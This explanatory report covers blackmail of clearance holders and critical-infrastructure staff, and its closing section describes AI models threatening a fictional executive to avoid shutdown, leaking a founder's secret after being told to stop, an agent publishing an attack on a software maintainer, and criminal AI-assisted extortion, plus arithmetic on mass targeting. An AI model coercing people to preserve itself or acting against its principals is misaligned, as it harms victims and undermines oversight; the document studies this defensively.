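| Gave personal details to a woman abroad | Foreign contact that raises the risk of pressure | Prompt reporting of the contact and the threat |
| Ran up debts to pay her | Inability to pay what he owes | Causes largely beyond his control, if he then acted responsibly |

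The call counts as sexual behavior even though the two never met, because the guideline includes conduct by "audio, visual, electronic, or written transmission." But the main danger is coercion, and the technician can remove most of the blackmailer's leverage by disclosing the call himself to the people the blackmailer threatened to tell. He can then argue that the recording no longer makes him vulnerable.

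When damaging information emerges about a clearance holder, adjudicators should first consider whether he reported it himself. They also consider whether he told the whole truth and sought help. They can let him keep the clearance with a warning, or with measures to manage the risk.

None of this guarantees the outcome. Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, and they may suspend a clearance while they decide. A technician who reports could be off the watch schedule within days, and his shipmates would wonder why. In one recent case, administrative judge Foreman (2025) granted a clearance despite concerns about sexual behavior and personal conduct. In another, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals denied a contractor's clearance over the same two concerns plus foreign influence and misuse of computers.

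Sexual conduct was seldom the reason for losing a clearance in the only broad review of cases found for this report. In *Security Clearances* (1995), GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined 129 denials, revocations and suspensions from fiscal year 1993. Sexual conduct appeared to be a key factor in nine. Other reasons included alcohol, drugs, mental health and security violations. GAO chose the cases by judgment rather than at random, so the share is only a rough guide, and it is more than thirty years old.

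### The duty to report blackmail

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information* (2017), or Directive 3, also requires clearance holders to report as soon as possible any attempt at blackmail or coercion "to obtain classified information or other information specifically prohibited by law from disclosure." Those who fail to report one can lose their clearance.

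The blackmail clause in Directive 3 leaves out most of the demands that extortionists make. It does not cover a demand for $500, or a demand to unlock a door or close a valve, which would worry a security officer far more. Other parts of the directive may cover such cases, because clearance holders must also report contact with a suspected foreign intelligence service and any contact with a foreigner that involves exchanging personal information. Agencies can add their own reporting duties. But a technician ordered by a blackmailer to leave a door open could read the blackmail clause and reasonably conclude that it did not apply to him. Adding the words "or to carry out any act" to the clause would fix this.

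A report must include the dates, the blackmailer's name and electronic address, the information he wanted and the current status of the matter. It doesn't have to describe the secret itself, but the victim must explain the background and could hardly do that without mentioning the video. The agency may share the report with counterintelligence officers and the police.

The duty to report makes silence riskier at the start, which should encourage people to report early, but it discourages those who have already waited. After three weeks, a victim has to explain both the video and the delay, and the blackmailer can threaten to reveal both. The directive can also discourage him from confiding in friends at work, because clearance holders must report a colleague's criminal conduct, heavy debts, or anything else that raises doubts about the colleague's eligibility. A friend with a clearance might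 therefore have to report him.

Contractors have had the same duties under a federal rule since 2021, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) inspects them for compliance. ClearanceJobs, a news site for clearance holders, calls the requirements murky when read alongside the clearance questionnaire and each agency's own rules, and says some people have been accused of non-compliance as a result.

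The government now relies more on what contractors disclose. Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (April 2026), the agency no longer reinvestigates cleared contractors at set intervals. Instead, contractors submit an updated questionnaire every five years, while automated checks look for things such as arrests and bad debts. Those checks would probably miss a few payments to a scammer.

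### What military investigators tell victims

All three services tell victims to keep the evidence and come forward. CID's brochure advises soldiers to stop all contact, pay nothing, save the messages, and tell both their command and CID. Soldiers who can't reach CID should go to their security officer, supervisor or command. Many victims fear these people, and the brochure acknowledges that worry about consequences reduces reporting.

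According to *The dangers of social media* (Giguere, 2014), NCIS gave Marines in Okinawa similar advice, telling victims to notify the local authorities, their chain of command and NCIS. The office had handled more than 25 investigations and reports since 2012, with losses of nearly $20,000. Its investigator thought Marines were especially reluctant to report because of their strong-willed culture. A cybersecurity chief at the base assured them that the main purpose was to protect their privacy, but victims who have to tell their chain of command lose much of that privacy.

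OSI further protects privacy with an anonymous tip line, the kind of channel recommended by the agent Brading quotes. Reporting can also get images taken down quickly. The agent tells victims that they are not the first and are not at fault.

Under the clearance rules, an airman who sends an unsigned tip gets no credit for reporting voluntarily, because nobody knows that he did. If the blackmailer wanted classified information, an unsigned tip would probably not satisfy the airman's duty to report either. An anonymous line may be most useful as a first step, where he can find out what would happen if he gave his name.

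### Gay staff and the secret that the rules made dangerous

The government's treatment of gay employees is the clearest test of how rules affect blackmail, because officials changed the rules while the secret stayed the same.

Fear of blackmail was one reason for excluding gay people. In 1953, Executive Order 10450 made "sexual perversion" a ground for removal from the federal service, and agencies dismissed gay employees under it as security risks. *Homosexuality and Personnel Security* (Sarbin, 1991) reports that more than 600 people lost their jobs on this charge in 16 months, some of them at the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture. British officials reasoned similarly. A March 1956 statement to Parliament, quoted in a Canadian police file published by the LGBT Purge Fund (2025), warned that "character defects" could expose a man to blackmail by foreign agents, and John Vassall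 was already passing documents to the KGB by then.

The exclusion of gay employees gave the blackmailer most of his power. An adulterous clerk could confess to his security officer and perhaps keep his job, but a gay clerk who confessed would lose his, so confessing would harm him about as much as exposure. A foreign officer needed only to threaten to inform a gay clerk's own government.

In 1975 the Civil Service Commission stopped agencies from refusing to employ people because of their sexual orientation, but clearance rules stayed vague or restrictive until the early 1990s. In 1988 the National Security Agency began to give some gay people access to its most closely held intelligence, according to *Gays in the Foreign Service* (1992), an article from AFSA, the diplomats' professional association.

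Under a 1987 Defense Department regulation, an applicant who concealed his sexual orientation from relatives and coworkers could lose his eligibility for a clearance, since a blackmailer could threaten to tell them. An applicant who told them himself removed that threat, but he had to reveal the same information a blackmailer might have exposed.

GAO found eight people whose clearances the government had revoked before 1991 and who thought their sexual orientation had affected the investigations. Five worked for contractors and had concealed their orientation or had relationships with foreigners. All five appealed, and three got their clearances back. The auditors concluded that the revocations were apparently for concealment rather than orientation. That distinction seems too generous, because the department did not require heterosexual employees to tell their families whom they slept with.

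In his study for PERSEREC, the center that keeps Herbig's database, Sarbin argued that a blackmailer's power comes from the penalties that follow disclosure, and that the vulnerability of a gay person who is open, or willing to be, "virtually disappears." He had made the same point to the Los Angeles Times (1989), saying that any personal secret makes someone vulnerable.

The study's evidence is weaker than its argument. Six of the 117 American spies then in PERSEREC's database were gay, or about 5 percent. Sarbin cites estimates that 3 to 5 percent of men are exclusively gay, so the figure looks unremarkable, but the dismissals make it as hard to interpret as Herbig's later count. Sarbin also concluded that blackmail was not behind any of the six cases, but one of the men, Raymond DeChamplain, an Air Force sergeant arrested in Bangkok in 1971, said that Soviet agents had blackmailed him.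 Sarbin considered money the main motive, since DeChamplain was deep in debt and took $3,800 for documents. DeChamplain's coworkers already knew he was gay, though they had not told his commander.

Sarbin reports one case in which the threat failed. Foreign agents tried to force a woman to spy by threatening to reveal that she was a lesbian. She refused and reported them, which meant revealing her secret to the government. Sarbin attributes the story to the head of the Defense Investigative Service and gives no date or details, but it shows that the penalties of the time did not stop everyone from reporting.

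In August 1995, Executive Order 12968 barred the government from discriminating by sexual orientation when granting access to classified information. A Department of Defense memorandum still cited the order in February 2026. Directive 4 repeats the ban and bars adjudicators from drawing any adverse conclusion from orientation alone.

The change did not help gay service members much at first. The military expelled about 1,500 people a year over allegations of homosexuality in the 1980s, according to GAO's *Defense Force Management* (1992), and until 2011 it still discharged those who said openly that they were gay. Peter Debbins, who blamed his spying on Russian blackmail over his attraction to men, served in the Army during those years. If he was telling the truth, the Russians could use the risk of discharge against him, which they could not have done to a civilian with the same clearance.

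Policy on transgender service members has recently moved the other way. JAG Defense, a law firm, describes February 2025 guidance under which service by people with a history of gender dysphoria is "not clearly consistent with the interests of national security." The government's stated reason is medical fitness, not blackmail, but service members who have kept such a diagnosis private now risk their careers if it comes out, as gay service members did before 2011. *A History of LGBT Officers & the Central Intelligence Agency* (2026) describes how the CIA moved over seven decades from purging LGBT officers to embracing them, a change the second Trump administration has begun to undo.

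### Why fewer Americans spied under coercion

Coercion became rarer among the spies in Herbig's database after 1980. She attributes this to wider acceptance of gay people and the end of the Iron Curtain, which removed the two most common means of coercion. Soviet-bloc services could once threaten relatives living under their control, as well as Americans posted to cities like Warsaw.

The timing fits this explanation only partly. Most of the fall came between people who began spying before 1980 and those who began in the 1980s. The Iron Curtain stood for nearly all of that decade, and the Defense Department still treated homosexuality as a security concern. Soviet officers were also still interested in blackmail. Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the Moscow embassy in the mid-1980s, told investigators that his handler had asked which staff were vulnerable, including which were gay.

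The early drop is probably not due to chance. Five people in the first two groups spied solely or mainly because of coercion, and all five began before 1980. If coercion had been equally common in both groups, that would happen only about 2 percent of the time. Social attitudes may have changed faster than the rules, in which case part of Herbig's explanation would still hold.

Another possibility is that intelligence services needed blackmail less. Sarbin noted in 1991 that most Americans who tried to sell secrets had volunteered, and a service with volunteers has little reason to collect sexually compromising photographs of diplomats.

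A lack of leverage is also a doubtful explanation for why coercion is rare. Americans still have affairs, debts and criminal pasts, and webcams have made compromising recordings far easier to get than they were in Cold War Moscow. If a shortage of usable secrets had been the main obstacle, blackmail should have returned when webcams became common. Either it did and the cases remain secret, or intelligence services found that money and flattery worked better. The end of the Iron Curtain probably helped keep coercion rare, but it can't be the original cause.

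### Secrets that honesty does not protect

The credit for reporting voluntarily applies only to the clearance and does not bind commanders or prosecutors. Army CID says its agents want to help a soldier who comes forward about blackmail, but its 2019 warning contains no promise that he will escape punishment for what he reveals. Clearance adjudicators can also count criminal sexual behavior against him even if nobody prosecuted it.

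Someone who really did exchange pictures with a minor, bought drugs, or had an extramarital affair that is an offense under military law may be right to think that reporting the blackmailer means confessing to the police. This is hardly a concern for a single airman who undressed on camera for an adult. The South Carolina inmates exploited the fear of confessing in men who had committed no crime. Investigators could hardly have promised those men immunity before checking whether the girl existed, but they could tell an anonymous caller that an angry father asking for money for counseling bills is a known scam. A victim can also tell a chaplain or defense lawyer the whole story in confidence, though this does not count as a report.

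Reporting offers the least protection to a victim who has already obeyed the blackmailer. A sailor who has handed over one classified page could go to prison if he confesses, and no standing amnesty covers him. Prosecutors can offer leniency case by case, but he or his lawyer would have to approach them before knowing what they would offer.

Automatic bars on hiring create similar secrets, because an applicant who lies to get past one begins the job with something to hide. The lie is often more damaging than the original conduct. The FBI is dropping its absolute ban on applicants who have ever paid for sex and will look at the circumstances instead, according to Tucker (2026), in *What is that saying about the applicant pool?* The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing an unnamed person familiar with the guidance, reports that the FBI will still reject applicants who paid for sex within the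 last ten years, three or more times, or while in a position of trust. Someone with a single paid encounter twelve years ago can now admit it with some hope of being hired. These are the FBI's hiring standards, and the 13 guidelines for clearances apply separately across the government, as ClearanceJobs points out.

### Nuclear plants, power grids and water systems

Some staff at civilian nuclear plants hold clearances, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* applies Directive 3 to them. Most plant workers have no clearance, only the plant's permission to enter protected areas unescorted.

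These workers must promptly report their own arrests and court cases, and they must also report worrying behavior in colleagues. Colleagues might therefore report a frightened operator who stops sleeping or starts borrowing money. But the access rule doesn't specifically require workers to report blackmail, and it has no equivalent of the credit that adjudicators give for voluntary reporting. Plants also share information about people who have lost access, so an operator may fear that telling his supervisor could keep him from working anywhere in the industry.

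Federal rules leave more to the employer at other utilities. Grid companies must repeat the criminal-history check on key staff every seven years, but federal rules do not require those staff to report a threat. Water operators usually undergo no federal vetting. A union or civil service rules may protect a city employee, while a private company can often dismiss a worker for embarrassing it. Neither worker has an equivalent of OSI, whose agents handle such cases regularly and have no say over their jobs.

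The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which advises these industries, updated its voluntary guide to insider threats in September 2026, Edwards (2026) reports in *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*. The update adds case studies and covers both physical and cyber threats. A utility that wanted its operators to report blackmail could adopt a short written promise that nobody will lose their job for being blackmailed, or for the private and lawful conduct behind it, if they report the threat before doing what the blackmailer demands. Without that last condition, the promise would also protect an operator who had already opened a valve for the blackmailer.

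### Whether any of this raises reporting

There is very little evidence on how clearance and reporting rules change victims' choices. OSI's view that anonymity helps is an experienced agent's opinion, and Brading gives no figures for the tip line. In Okinawa, cases became five times more frequent between 2012 and 2014. The investigator took this as growth in the crime, but it could also reflect Marines becoming more willing to report.

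There is slightly better evidence about the end of the exclusion of gay staff. GAO asked more than 30 gay and lesbian publications to invite complaints about clearances, and heard of three cases from 1991, five from 1992, one from 1993 and none from the first eleven months of 1994. People apparently had less to fear from the process after agencies changed their rules. But GAO counted complaints about investigators, and nobody counted how many gay employees reported a blackmailer before and after the rules changed.

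The government could answer much of this from its own records. Directive 3 requires agencies to collect reports of blackmail, and adjudicators record what happens to each clearance. Agencies could publish how many people report sextortion each year, and how many of them keep their clearances, without revealing anyone's secret. If 98 percent kept them, investigators would have a better argument for reporting than current pamphlets offer. If only 70 percent did, victims would have reason to stay silent, and the rules would need to change before the advice to report could work.

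## What changes when the blackmailer is an AI

People made all of the threats described so far. Since 2025, researchers have also recorded AI models writing blackmail messages that nobody asked for, almost always in staged tests. These tests give fairly good evidence of when a model will threaten someone. There is much less evidence about how an operator would respond to such a threat, and most of it comes from laboratory games and one unusual case involving a software volunteer.

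### Models that threatened a fictional executive

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published "Agentic Misalignment," a set of experiments on AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email instead of only answering questions. The researchers gave models access to a fictional company's email, where a model could learn that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. In many runs the model then wrote to him and threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the shutdown.

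Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65 to 96 percent for the leading ones. The rate was 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived, since the emails drew attention to the affair and the model had few other ways to avoid the shutdown. Anthropic partly agreed. According to Fortune (2025), the company emphasized that it had limited the models' choices, and its researchers said leading models would normally refuse harmful requests.

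Later work at Anthropic gives the critics some support. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model had treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests it was partly playing a character.

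This makes the rates a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. But a model could still do so when a real situation resembles a thriller, because even if it is only continuing a story, it can send a real email. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in about 55 percent of runs where it concluded the situation was real and about 7 percent of runs where it concluded it was a test.

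### How training raises or lowers the rate

Kutasov and colleagues traced the behavior to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had no examples of the model using tools. They tried several ways to fill the gap and measured the average rate of misbehavior over three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

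Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down a very similar temptation reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1 percent. The researchers matched that result with one twenty-eighth as much text by using conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

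The Next Web (2026) reported in May that every Claude model since October 2025 had scored zero on the test. However, a low score on the test does not guarantee good behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after training on scenarios like the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations.

Other kinds of training raise the rate. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, a set of rules that included honesty and avoiding harm. They then rewarded it for breaking those rules, either by answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems or by cheating on programming tasks. Afterward the models took harmful actions more often in Anthropic's misalignment scenarios, although the increase from the programming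 tasks was slight.

Teaching the rules first did not prevent this. The rule training had not lowered the rate of harmful actions in those scenarios to begin with, and two of the three rule-trained versions did somewhat worse than the original model. Giving the model reasons for its rules also made little difference, contrary to Anthropic's result. The reasons may have been too weak for a fair test, since the researchers justified the rule against harm by citing America's lead in AI. They also trained each version only once.

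In the study, 60 steps of reward training without the rule training raised the share of harmful answers to the disguised requests from 8 to 82 percent. Anyone who can download a model and pay for a modest amount of training can probably remove much of its reluctance, so an operator can infer little from Claude's score of zero about the software an extortionist will use.

Newer tests have found models that help a person with blackmail or expose secrets unasked. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations with 14 models from six companies. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote. In another, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a startup founder who had paid himself $35,000 and hidden it from his investors. It leaked the payment to the lawyer handling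 the startup's closure and later warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop.

That second run contained no threat. An assistant that can read an operator's files could expose his secret without giving him a chance to bargain. However, the researchers adjusted the scenarios until they found failures, so these runs show what the models can do but not how often they do it.

### No real person had to answer

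The executive in Anthropic's tests was a scripted character, so the tests couldn't show whether a real person would give in. Even if a model sends a threat in 96 percent of runs, we don't know how often the threat would work. There appears to be no published experiment in which an AI blackmailed a real person, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve a realistic one. Several experiments do show how people behave when a machine pressures them in a game.

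In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), 64 students each played 500 rounds against a computer program and were told it was a program. In each round, both sides chose to cooperate or defect. They got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one side defected, it got 5 points and the other got nothing. Half of the students faced an "extortionate" program, which never cooperated in the round after a student defected and cooperated only 54 to 69 percent of the time after a student cooperated.

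A student who always gave in would therefore average about 1.9 points a round and the program about 3.7, while one who always refused would get about 1. Giving in earned more points despite the unfair split, and the students gradually learned to do it, cooperating in 56 percent of the first 100 rounds and 76 percent of the last 100. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, players who did not know that they faced a program cooperated with an extortionate one only half as much as with a generous one. This fits the idea that people resent unfairness less when it comes from a machine. But the earlier games lasted only 60 rounds, so the students in the later experiment may have cooperated more because they had more time to learn.

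In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026), 1,395 people bid for a prize worth 100 points in an auction where both bidders pay but only the higher one wins. A bidder who is behind is tempted to keep raising to avoid losing what he has already bid, much as a sextortion victim pays again to protect the first payment. The median price rose by 6.7 points when people learned that their opponent was or might be human, and fell by 8.8 when they learned that it might be a machine trained to play optimally. Describing the opponent only as "an AI" had no detectable effect.

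The labels changed how often people raised their own bid while already ahead, but not how often people responded when they were behind. A blackmail victim is in the position of those who were behind, so on this evidence, learning that the sender is an AI might change his behavior very little.

Two other experiments suggest how an AI could have a stronger hold over a victim. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people who could exchange messages with an AI partner cooperated with it no less than with a human one, and they almost always kept their promises to it. A victim who has typed "I'll do it" to an AI may feel bound by the promise. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people could take only a box whose contents depended on a prediction of their choice, or take that box and a guaranteed reward. More of them gave up the guaranteed reward when an AI made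 the prediction than when a random system did. A victim who believes an AI can predict whom he will tell might not try to tell anyone.

All of these people were playing for points or small sums, and none had a secret at stake, so the games are better evidence about attitudes to machines than about what a technician would do to keep a compromising video from his mother.

### The agent that attacked a software volunteer

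Scott Shambaugh, an engineer in Denver, helps maintain matplotlib, a free software library that many scientists use to draw graphs. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human contributor and had reserved that task for beginners. The agent then published an attack on him on February 11 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1373*, 2026). According to WTOP's *Are you ready for AI to defame you online* (2026), the post ran to about a thousand words, accused him of hypocrisy and prejudice, and mixed personal details from the internet with invented ones. The agent linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code, with the line "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026).

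Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision, though it was not strictly blackmail, because the agent published first and was not threatening to reveal anything hidden. Shambaugh was also like an operator in that code he approves ends up on a great many computers.

The attempt failed. WTOP reports that Shambaugh laughed at the post and left the code out. He published his own version of events, partly to protect his reputation, and asked whoever ran the agent to get in touch. The agent posted an apology. Its owner eventually came forward anonymously. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its account became inactive.

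Shambaugh told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he was "never fearful at all" about the AI-written post because he knew there was no unhinged person behind it. This is the best real-world evidence that a victim may find an AI easier to defy than a human. But he had the technical background to recognize an agent, the agent openly identified itself as an AI, and he had no secret for it to find. He could also show the whole exchange to anyone, which someone blackmailed over a compromising video can't do.

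Shambaugh was more worried about other people. A few days later, he wrote that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quotes him asking how many people would send $10,000 in bitcoin to keep an affair secret if the demand came from a sender who knew intimate details of their lives. The question is reasonable, but his own case doesn't answer it.

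The agent may not have acted alone. Its owner said that nobody had told it to attack Shambaugh and that nobody had read the post beforehand, and released its instructions, which included "Don't stand down." In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post on its own, a 20 percent chance that its owner directed it and a 5 percent chance that a person was posing as an AI. His evidence included 59 hours of continuous activity on the agent's account. Willison thought an agent could plausibly do this by itself, but noted that a person could easily have prompted it.

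### Criminals who use AI for extortion

People have used AI to extort money. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal also used the model to choose ransom amounts based on the stolen financial records and to write the ransom notes.

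The victims were organizations and the demands were for money, so the case is weak evidence of what a threatened operator would do. But it shows that AI can do work that used to need a team. The South Carolina inmates sometimes needed a second man to play the police officer, whereas a model could play every part, in any language, and answer each victim within seconds.

### Finding secrets and holding a victim's attention

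Stasi officers took a year or more to study a candidate, but in Anthropic's tests a model found leverage by reading one inbox. An AI with access to a plant's email, or to a large set of stolen data, could quickly examine every employee and pick out those with the most to hide. It could also link an anonymous dating-site account to a control-room operator who had reused an old username.

An AI that could identify vulnerable employees would help a blackmailer, because choosing victims at random wastes most of the effort. But a shortage of secrets was probably never the main obstacle, since webcams made compromising material easier to get and brought no known wave of coerced American spies. The employer could also see some of what an AI might find in its email, so its security staff could run the same search and offer help first.

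The bigger change may be in how many victims a blackmailer can keep engaged at once. The Northern Bank gang talked to two men by phone for a whole day, and a gang can do that with only a few people. An AI could do it with hundreds at once, giving none of them time to call a friend. Working at that scale would also leave more evidence, because investigators could more easily recognize messages that follow the same pattern, and victims could more easily find them described online.

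The inmates could not safely carry out their threat to call the police, but an AI cannot be shamed or jailed, so it might publish at once. That makes its threat more believable and its promise of silence less believable. An AI is no better able than a person to prove that it has deleted a video. The company that runs the model may also keep a record of everything the model has processed, which would leave a copy that neither the victim nor the blackmailer controls.

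An AI blackmailer may still have something to lose. In Anthropic's scenario, the AI made the threat to avoid being shut down, and the executive could have forwarded the message to the IT department and had it shut down sooner. An agent running on its owner's computer, as Rathbun was, is harder to stop. Shambaugh told Weiss that tracing the owner would have taken a subpoena to the website that hosted the code, then more subpoenas to the email companies.

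### Forged images and denials

A blackmailer who can forge a convincing video can target any operator at a site, not only those with something to hide. But an innocent man has much less to fear from reporting the threat. In the earlier model of the victim's choice, obeying carried an expected harm of 30 even if the demand itself did him no harm. Suppose that reporting a forgery carries a harm of only 10, rather than 40, because he has nothing to confess. He should then always report it.

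A target's ability to resist blackmail over a forged video depends on whether he expects others to believe him when he says it is fake. If he expects his wife or commander to doubt him, he is in nearly the same position as a man with a real secret. Employers could help by telling staff in advance that forged videos are common and that reporting one will not count against them.

Forgery also helps people blackmailed with real videos, because they can now claim the videos are fake. Legal scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend. It may be small for video. In survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation kept more support when the evidence was a written report, but gained little when it was a video. However, the participants were judging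 strangers, and a victim's family may be more willing to believe a denial.

A service member who tells his family that a real video is fake weakens the blackmailer's threat. But if he tells a security investigator the same thing, he can normally lose his clearance for the lie alone, and the blackmailer gains a second, worse secret to use against him.

Faked kidnappings may be a greater danger than faked nudity, because people will do more to save their families than to hide a secret. A photograph of hostages at gunpoint convinced the Dublin bank worker's colleagues, and software can now produce one from a family's holiday pictures. In December 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were altering photos from social media to fake kidnappings. Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that a caller had demanded $1 million while she listened to what sounded like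 her daughter sobbing. She found out within minutes that her daughter was safe.

A fake kidnapping is easy to disprove if the victim of the call can reach the person supposedly taken. The caller therefore has to keep the victim on the line and forbid other calls, which leaves very little time to get anything done. But an operator in the middle of a shift could do a great deal of damage in ten minutes. Sites could prepare by giving staff a silent way to ask a colleague to check on their families.

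### The arithmetic of many attempts

An AI can write to many operators at once. Suppose it approaches 20, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of complying, a 30 percent chance of reporting, and a 65 percent chance of doing neither. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often operators obey a demand for an act.

Each operator has a 95 percent chance of not complying, so the chance that none of the 20 complies is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, and the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent. Each has a 70 percent chance of not reporting, so the chance that nobody reports is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1 percent. The last column of the table gives the chance that somebody complies and nobody reports.

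| Operators approached | At least one complies | Nobody reports | At least one complies and nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 34% | 7% |
| 5 | 23% | 17% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.08% | 0.06% |

Which column applies depends mostly on whether the act can be finished before security staff respond to a report. If one person can do it in five minutes and the damage is irreversible, a report an hour later comes too late, and the blackmailer's chance of success is 64 percent. If the act takes several days of preparation, or if security staff can block it by changing the locks and putting a second person on each shift, a single report probably ends the attempt. In that case, approaching more than three people lowers the blackmailer's chance of success.

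The AI could instead approach one operator at a time and stop at the first report. The outcome depends only on operators who comply or report, and 5 comply for every 30 who report, so the chance that one complies before anyone reports is 14 percent. This is better than any figure in the last column, but it requires the AI to know when someone has reported. That is hard to tell from outside, because an operator who has reported may go just as silent as one who is frightened.

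Targets who report the blackmail may also pretend to cooperate. Suppose investigators ask half of the 30 percent who report to play along. Of every 100 targets, 15 would then be pretending to comply and five would really comply, so three out of four apparent successes would be traps. A blackmailer who needs an operator to act reliably would have to check every promise, which takes time and leaves traces.

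The results depend heavily on the reporting and compliance rates. If only 8 percent report, as on the sextortion forum, the chance that at least one of 20 complies and nobody reports rises from 0.06 percent to about 13 percent. If only 0.5 percent comply, because most people would rather face exposure than commit sabotage, the chance that at least one of 20 complies falls from 64 percent to about 10 percent. To get back to 64 percent, the blackmailer would have to target about 205 operators, far more than most sites have on any one system.

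An AI that is not targeting a particular site can try many more people. It could write to one operator at each of 1,000 water utilities, and a report at one utility would protect the other 999 only if somebody warned them quickly. Water utilities, many of them small, would need a channel that reaches all of them within hours.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that operators decide independently whether to report, because people at one site share the same managers, rumors and training. Suppose that 10 percent of operators would report at half of all sites, and 50 percent at the other half. The average is still 30 percent, but the chance that none of 20 operators at a site reports is about 6 percent, roughly 75 times higher than if every operator were 30 percent likely to report. Nearly all of that risk comes from the sites where few people report, so raising the reporting rate there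 would protect against an AI far more than raising it at the other sites.
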